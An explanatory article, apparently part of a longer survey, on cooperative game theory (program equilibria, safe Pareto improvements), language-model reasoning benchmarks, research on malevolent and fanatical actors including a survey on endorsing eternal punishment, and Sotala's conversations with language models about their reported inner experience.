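Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. At each step there is a 5 percent chance that the program cooperates without looking any further, and a 95 percent chance that it starts another simulation. If T is the average number of steps, including the last, then:

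T = 1 + (1 − ε)T, so T = 1/ε = 20

The chance that the simulation is still running after 100 steps is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent, and the chance that it runs forever is zero. The last program to run always cooperates, and each program above it copies that action, so both players cooperate.

Neither player can do better with another program. Suppose the opponent's program cooperates with probability r. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)r, and the opponent can expect:

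(1 − r) + 3[ε + (1 − ε)r] = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)r

With ε at 0.05, an opponent that always defects gets $1.15 and one that always cooperates gets $3. Only the opponent's behaviour matters, so spaces and variable names in its code make no difference.

The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Oesterheld proved that other strategies that respond only to the last move can also be converted into programs for a single game, and that the programs keep properties of the original strategies, such as how easily an opponent can exploit them.

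Filan (2026) raised two weaknesses of the program in *49*, an interview with Oesterheld for the podcast AXRP. A smaller ε offers less to exploit but makes the simulation longer. Oesterheld agreed that this was wasteful and suggested software could recognise the pattern and skip most of the steps. The program also cooperates with opponents who would have cooperated anyway, so it misses chances to take advantage of them. He thought this was hard to fix, and not obviously bad if a strategic opponent might be testing how the program treats unconditional cooperators.

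The model assumes that players can verify which program the other side is running. It also lets each program see only one simulated action, which limits the strategies available. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) designed programs that can sustain many more outcomes. They also proved that without a shared source of random numbers, simulation-based programs cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs can.

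### Safe Pareto improvements

It is easy to see what two players should agree on if they would otherwise both defect, but much harder if each expects to win. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who worked with him on several of these papers, looked for agreements that help both sides even if nobody can predict what would happen without them.

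In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each can raise an army or not, and can demand the desert or refrain. Aliceland's payoff comes first:

| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
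| No army, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| No army, refrain | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts. Raising an army is better whatever the other country does, so both commissions will raise one. They may then both demand the desert and start a war, in which each country loses 3. The parliaments could agree to settle for 1 each, but a country that expects to get 2 would refuse.

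Instead, the parliaments can forbid both armies and tell their commissions to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war, with a payoff of −3 each. The commissions then face the payoffs in the top left quarter of the table, so they should make the same demands as before. If they would have gone to war, they now clash without armies, and each country's actual payoff is 1, a gain of 4. Neither country loses anything in any other case.

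Formally, a new game is a safe Pareto improvement on the original if, with certainty, every player's payoff from the delegates' play is at least as high in the new game. The countries can therefore accept the agreement without estimating how often the commissions would demand the desert. If each commission did so a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, war would break out once in 16 games and the agreement would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

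Oesterheld and Conitzer made two assumptions about the delegates. The first is that delegates never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and that removing such actions doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption is easier to doubt because names can matter. For example, people who have to meet in a city without arranging a place often choose a famous landmark. Oesterheld and Conitzer replied that such context is extra information and not part of the game itself. Where it matters, either the assumption doesn't apply or the context has to be carried over along with the actions.

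The delegates must also act as if a clash meant a loss of 3, although it doesn't. Without armies, demanding the desert always gives a country a better real payoff, so each parliament would be tempted to secretly tell its commission to demand it every time. The instructions therefore have to be public and binding, and each must apply only if the other country gives a matching one. Baumann's surrogate goals rely on a similar pretence, since an AI system has to respond to threats against a harmless aim as seriously as to threats against its real ones.

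### Checking promises and sharing the gains

It may be impossible to verify what a delegate wants, so *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that anyone can check afterwards by watching what the players do. The players can promise in advance which real actions will follow from each result of a "token game", then make their own decisions in that game by writing their choices on paper.

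Their example is a dispute between two countries over a sea passage. By default, each country gets 2 if both use diplomacy and −10 if both send their navies. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The token game turns each payoff v into 0.6v + 2, so 2 becomes 3.2, 0 becomes 2 and 5 stays the same. The extra value comes from lotteries over actions that neither country would choose by itself. The published table gives −5.5 if both send their navies, but the formula gives −4, which the countries could achieve with an even lottery between diplomacy and war. With that correction, the token game has the same structure as the original and no result is worse for either side.

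In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), Oesterheld and Conitzer extended the idea to people who choose which game others will play. For instance, an auction designer could sometimes show that one set of rules is better than another without predicting how bidders will behave under either.

A game often has several safe improvements, and players may disagree about which to choose. In the desert example, the countries might replace war with a payoff of 1 each, or with 2 for Aliceland and 0 for Bobbesia. Both countries prefer either option to the −3 each gets from war, so they have to bargain over the gains. If they fail to agree, they play the original game.

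In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) tested this on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player. Letting players pay each other in token games made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on an improvement, because players can use them to shift gains from one player to the other.

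They also proposed selling the risk of a bad outcome to an outsider. Suppose two drivers in a game of chicken lose 9 each if they crash, while every other outcome gives them 6 in total. They could promise that if both choose not to swerve, they will avoid the crash anyway and pay an outsider 24. This would leave them with −9 each, the same as after a crash, so their incentives would not change. If the outsider thinks there is a 1 in 36 chance that both will choose not to swerve, the promise is worth 2/3 to her. The drivers can sell it for that price and keep the money whatever happens.

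The Center on Long-Term Risk made safe Pareto improvements the subject of a 2026 research agenda. Its broader definition covers any such change to how agents bargain, not only new instructions to delegates. The definition includes the renegotiation programs that DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé described in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). For instance, two AI systems might demand 50 and 80 percent of a resource and be ready to use a doomsday device if they cannot agree. With renegotiation, they would keep the same demands but agree in advance to fight without the device.

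Making conflict less damaging could encourage agents to demand more, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. The agenda predicts that agents will agree to a safe improvement only if it does not have this effect, but work on stating that condition precisely is still under way. The agenda also warns that people may rule out such agreements by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its goals without human approval. If a war then killed all humans, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. CLR plans to test whether current language models make similar mistakes, write advice for AI companies and prepare for AI systems that can do part of the research.

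### Language models and questions without answer keys

Oesterheld went on to academic research after leaving FRI. In the 2021 conference version of their paper on delegates, Oesterheld and Conitzer listed Duke University as their affiliation. According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he completed his doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. While there, he was also assistant director of the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. He now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, where he studies how well language models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check.

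Language models can face games between copies in practice, because a company can run many copies of the same model at once, whereas for humans such games are mostly thought experiments. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions in DTBench, a test of how models reason about Newcomb-like problems. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 407 multiple-choice questions, which cover situations where someone accurately predicts a model's behaviour or the model interacts with near-copies of itself. Emery Cooper, another specialist in decision theory, checked every answer.

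Random guessing would get 40 percent of these questions right, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98 percent right in results up to 10 August 2026, so the test can hardly distinguish between the best models any more. Another 130 questions are about attitudes, such as whether a model would recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. They have no agreed answers and don't count towards the score. A model could therefore get full marks whether it favours evidential or causal decision theory.

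A larger dataset, LMCA, tests whether models can recognise good arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. It contains 560 short texts that defend a position and 1,461 counterarguments. Experts rated the counterarguments for qualities such as correctness and strength. A model rates the same counterarguments, and its score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. The experts do not fully agree, so Epoch AI gives the estimated maximum score as 85. Cooper rated all but 16 of the counterarguments and other experts rated only some, so a high score mostly shows agreement with her judgement.

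The team also tests whether models contradict themselves. For example, a model should never consider it more likely that two claims are both true than that one of them is. The test, ACCoRD, uses 567 such rules, which the researchers checked by hand. It can expose bad reasoning, but a model could be perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

Cooper and colleagues combine the three tests into an index, weighting LMCA at 60 percent and the other two at 20 percent each. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on 10 August 2026, with 73.6 out of an estimated maximum of about 91. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the team loosely estimated that the best models would start to approach the maximum on LMCA in about a year.

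## Historical, survey and observational work by Althaus and Sotala

Oesterheld's models show how agents with given goals might bargain, but not which people will do the bargaining or whether some of them will want others to suffer. Althaus studied these questions through history, personality research and surveys, at first with Baumann. More recently, Sotala has questioned language models about themselves.

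### Malevolent people in power

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann started from Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film of it again and again. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Mao enjoyed watching torture. To describe what such people have in common, Althaus and Baumann used four traits that psychologists call the dark tetrad:

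- Machiavellianism is manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with little concern for morality.
- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance and a constant need for admiration.
- Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with boldness and impulsiveness.
- Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's pain.

Someone who scores high on one of these traits tends to score high on the others. Mild forms are common, so Althaus and Baumann used "malevolent" only for people with very high levels of at least some of the traits.

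They thought such people often gain power because they want it more than others do, and because a talent for manipulation helps them get it. Some studies suggest that such people are overrepresented among business, military and political leaders.

The three dictators were chosen for the harm they did, so their cases cannot show how often malevolent leaders do harm or whether their personalities caused it. Althaus and Baumann accepted that political instability or extremist ideology might matter more than personality, but replied that some people who rose within autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, used their power comparatively well. This suggests that character matters when little else restrains a ruler, but these leaders also faced very different circumstances from Stalin or Mao. Althaus and Baumann called the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader long-term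 dangers "fairly weak".

They worried most about what such a person could do with future technology. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but a dictator with an obedient superintelligence and a copy of his mind on a computer might never have to give up power.

Althaus and Baumann mainly proposed developing tests of malevolence that people cannot cheat. A clever psychopath can lie on a questionnaire. A standard psychopathy checklist also counts impulsiveness, although people who are cruel and self-controlled are probably more dangerous and less likely to end up in court. Althaus and Baumann considered interviewing former colleagues, or using brain scans to detect pleasure at seeing pain. According to the EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors*, they also proposed political reforms, AI training environments with fewer malevolent traits, and choosing people with low malevolence scores as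 candidates for brain emulation.

Even a good test would wrongly flag many people if few are malevolent. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates for high office are dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 18 dangerous people and 49 harmless ones, so nearly three quarters of its positive results would be wrong. A positive result might justify a closer look at a candidate, but it would hardly justify a ban. Althaus and Baumann also warned that governments could use tests to brand their opponents as psychopaths.

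### How common are these traits?

*What is malevolence?* (2024) addresses the problem of measurement. Clare Harris, who later analysed Althaus's survey on eternal punishment, appears to have co-written it. In EA Forum comments under the name Clare_Diane, she calls what seems to be this essay "our piece" and thanks "David" for replying to a reader.

The essay defines malevolence more broadly, as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being or to fail to value it. It estimates that psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each affect about 2 percent of the population or more. Among people who took surveys on a website about dark traits, about 3 percent gave answers that would worry the authors if they came from someone with influence over powerful AI. In a study of more than 37,000 people, over 16 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant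 suffering themselves.

These figures don't measure how many people would act on such wishes, and visitors to a website about dark personality traits may differ from the general public. But the figures make it implausible that everyone in a position to control a powerful technology will be harmless, especially if malevolent people are more likely to seek such positions.

Good intentions are not a reliable safeguard. Stalin repeatedly risked prison for communism before he took power, and Hitler avoided meat for moral reasons. The authors say that some of them became interested in the subject after dealing with highly narcissistic and Machiavellian effective altruists. They still oppose demonising such people, partly because fear of a damning label makes everyone less honest about their own motives.

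Clare Harris has suggested measuring pupil responses, which people can't easily control. In a study of men in British secure hospitals, the pupils of 25 men who scored high on the interpersonal side of psychopathy widened less at unpleasant pictures than those of 27 men who scored low. The difference appeared within two seconds. She considers such studies too small to rely on. In *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks* (2024), Jamie Harris suggested using better measures on politicians and the staff of AI laboratories, either as background information or with a strict cutoff.

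### Ideological fanaticism

Some people commit atrocities because they sincerely believe it is right, not because they are cruel by temperament. Althaus and several co-authors, including Clare Harris, examined this danger in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026).

They define ideological fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and readiness to use any means. The most dangerous form requires all three. A Nazi who was uncertain of his views could still change his mind, and someone who hates but is unwilling to use violence does less damage. Fanatics may die for their cause, whereas malevolent people usually act in their own interest. Fanaticism and malevolence often occur together in leaders, while many followers are ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty.

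Fanatics are also hard to bargain with. If both sides consider the same site sacred, no division of it will satisfy them. Fanatics can make believable threats because they are willing to fight, but they can't make believable promises because they think the other side deserves punishment. Fanaticism is a serious problem for the safe Pareto improvements that Oesterheld studied, because replacing a war with a harmless substitute benefits both sides only if neither values the enemy's suffering for its own sake.

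The authors estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people could count as fanatics. They relied mainly on surveys about support for ideological violence, many of them 10 to 20 years old, and they admit that the total depends heavily on where one draws the line. Among authoritarian states, they think only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan are clearly under fanatical rule. Together these countries have about 2 percent of the world's population and 0.5 percent of its economic output.

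Even with a small share of power, such regimes could be dangerous if AI helped them last forever. Making AI obedient would not help if someone like Stalin controlled it. The authors therefore recommend restricting fanatical regimes' access to advanced chips, protecting AI models from theft and preventing coups that use AI. They also want developers to give AI systems a humane character, and they want a future constitution for space to ban deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being.

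### Counting atrocities

The best-known historical claim in this work is that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. The ten come from a list of 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people, and 266 million in total. The ten worst killed 181 million, or 68 percent.

They counted only intentional mass killing. An event qualified as fanatical if they judged totalitarian communism, fascist ethno-nationalism or religious fundamentalism to be among its few most important causes. The Taiping Rebellion, in which the followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought a holy war in nineteenth-century China, qualified, as did Stalin's and Mao's killings. The two exceptions were the First World War, which they attributed mainly to competition between great powers, and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which they attributed mainly to greed.

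The authors, who say they are not historians, made many debatable decisions. They split the Second World War into three entries. They included deaths from hunger and disease in three nineteenth-century cases because the records are poor, and estimated that violence directly caused only about half the deaths in two of them. Adjusting for world population would probably bring in the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the eight to seven.

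A broader count, which depends less on which events make the top ten, covers events with more than 500,000 deaths. These events killed 253 million people in total. The authors attribute 174 million of those deaths (69 percent) to fanatical actors and 16 percent to actors who were not fanatical.

One objection is that the method is circular, because selecting intentional killings and then finding fanatics behind them proves little. Althaus replied on the EA Forum that people also kill intentionally for land, money or personal power, and that the two exceptions show the result was not guaranteed. The argument isn't strictly circular, but selecting intentional killings does favour his conclusion, because it excludes many deaths from neglect and incompetence.

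Famines are the clearest example. The essay leaves out famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million. Althaus answered that including them would change little, because fanatical zeal drove the Great Leap Forward. The essay itself attributes those deaths to "delusional agricultural theories" rather than intentional killing.

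The fanatical share of deaths depends on how we classify the famines. If we add 28 million famine deaths in India as non-fanatical and 30 million in China as fanatical, the share falls from 69 to 66 percent. If we count both famines as non-fanatical, it falls to 56 percent, still a majority. Althaus also mentioned a Chinese famine in 1907, which would lower the share further.

Another reason Althaus leaves out accidents is that he expects advanced technology, which could end hunger and disease, to make the future depend more on what powerful people ultimately want. He gave a similar answer to a reader who was more worried about wild animals. He argued that people who love nature don't want animals to suffer and might accept a way to keep the forests without the suffering, whereas fanatics would refuse any such compromise.

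This assumes that people will stop causing suffering once they can do so cheaply. Factory farming gives reason to doubt this, because people tolerate it for modest savings. The authors also excluded it from their count, although they call it arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time.

Other readers objected that liberal states also commit atrocities. The United States encouraged and supported the mass killings of Indonesian communists in 1965–66. Althaus agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but attributed the killings largely to fanatical anti-communism and called American support a failure to live up to liberal principles. A critic compared this argument to a communist's claim that Stalin's crimes were "not real communism".

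Althaus replied that the cases differ. American officials had to hide such operations from Congress and the public, and the government later released documents about them, whereas a communist party that abolishes every check on its power is following its own doctrine. This is a good argument that liberal institutions make abuses easier to expose and correct. That helps people abroad less, because they can't vote in American elections and may die before the documents are released. The American operations also show that a democracy can help fanatics without being fanatical in its own constitution, which is easy to miss when comparing regime types.

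### Who would create hell?

Althaus and his co-authors worried most about people who want their enemies to suffer forever. In an early pilot mentioned in a discussion of *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, 22 percent of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish sinners.

The later survey covered 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The authors kept 1,084 of them, about 35 percent. (An almost unfiltered table in the supplementary material has 2,980.) To stay in the sample, participants had to:

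- pass two attention checks
- report having answered with complete honesty
- give a valid age between 18 and 110
- give percentages that added up to no more than 110 when asked how many people deserve extremely happy lives and how many deserve unbearable pain forever.

The limit was 110 rather than 100 to allow for small mistakes in arithmetic.

Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that if there were no hell, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The others were that the world should have a system that "makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever", and that the participant would create such a system if they could.

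Agreement alone was not enough for the main result. Participants also had to choose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and at least 1 percent when asked, "Of all the people in the world, what proportion deserve unbearable pain forever?" One percent of humanity is about 80 million people. The shares who met all three conditions were:

| Statement | US, Britain, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
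|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Althaus elsewhere put the results at roughly 16–19 percent of Chinese and 10–14 percent of American respondents. Most people in China are not religious, so belief in hell can't be the whole explanation.

The extra conditions greatly reduced the percentages. In Pakistan, 51 percent agreed with creating hell, but only 25 percent also chose "Forever", and 10.5 percent met all three conditions. The Pakistani data were the least reliable, since only 13 percent of participants there passed the filters.

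Careless clicking probably doesn't explain the whole result. Someone who answered at random would have a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing with a statement and a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever", and would almost always choose at least 1 percent. The chance of giving all three answers is therefore about 4 percent, well below most of the figures in the table. People who always pick the most extreme answer are a greater problem, though the rule about percentages should exclude many of them. Clare Harris also reported that the main result held when she put back everyone who had failed the attention checks.

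Comparisons between countries are less reliable. The authors recruited the main American and British samples through one website and the other four through another, and the sites attract different people. Among Americans, 39 percent on the first site were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 percent on the second. Translation may also have affected the answers. The difference between China and the United States could therefore be partly due to the method.

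It is also unclear how seriously people meant their answers. The authors suggest that some hurried participants may just have wanted to say "boo" to evil people, but add that powerful AI might one day make carrying out a wish as easy as ticking a box. The survey supports only the conclusion that a noticeable minority will endorse eternal torture on a questionnaire. It doesn't measure how many would still do so after thinking about it, or if they had the power to make it happen.

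### How people weigh happiness and suffering

Althaus proposed using surveys to find out how much weight people give to suffering, which he called their N-ratio. He later pursued a similar question with Lucius Caviola and colleagues in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), which reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants.

Participants thought a population needed more happy than unhappy people to be good overall, so they gave suffering somewhat more weight than happiness. They also thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. This conflicts with some philosophers' view that creating a happy person is morally neutral.

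Participants cared about both the total and the average welfare of a population, which sometimes led to odd judgements. Suppose 1,000 people each have a welfare of −80, and we add 1,000 people at −60. The average improves from −80 to −70, but the number of miserable people doubles and the total falls from −80,000 to −140,000. Participants tended to favour additions of this kind, but they gave more weight to the total when prompted to reflect.

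These results give limited support to suffering-focused ethics. Most people seem to give suffering extra weight, but they also value creating happiness. The change after reflection is a reason not to treat first answers as settled values, and even a stable majority could be wrong.

Althaus now also has a role in funding. In a public reply that did not name the funder, he wrote that "we" had planned to give about $30 million that year and might later give more than $100 million a year.

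### Sotala's conversations with language models

Sotala once worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He now works as an emotion coach and writer. In 2025 and 2026 he wrote about whether language models' reports of inner experience are made up.

Sotala used to think that language models were just making up their reports of internal experience. They learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, so a model could produce such descriptions without having any feelings. In *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* (2025), he wrote that he had become less certain, though he still found the subject confusing.

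Conversations like his can reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. If a model describes something like reluctance before refusing a request, for example, other researchers can check whether it does so regularly. But one person's conversations can't show how common the behaviour is, and the questions may shape the answers. An emotion coach is used to helping people put vague feelings into words, and the same gentle questions might lead a language model to describe convincingly feelings that it doesn't have.

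A better test would be to change a model's internal activity without telling it and see whether its reports change to match. If they did, the reports would contain some information about what happens inside the model, though they wouldn't prove that it has feelings.

Sotala has also given several models a version of Newcomb's problem. A choice between one box and two is easier to study than a report of a feeling, because anyone can repeat the question and count the answers. Telling a stable preference from chance still takes many trials with different wording. A model's training data may also include so much about the problem that the model repeats a familiar answer, and it might choose differently if a real reward depended on the choice.
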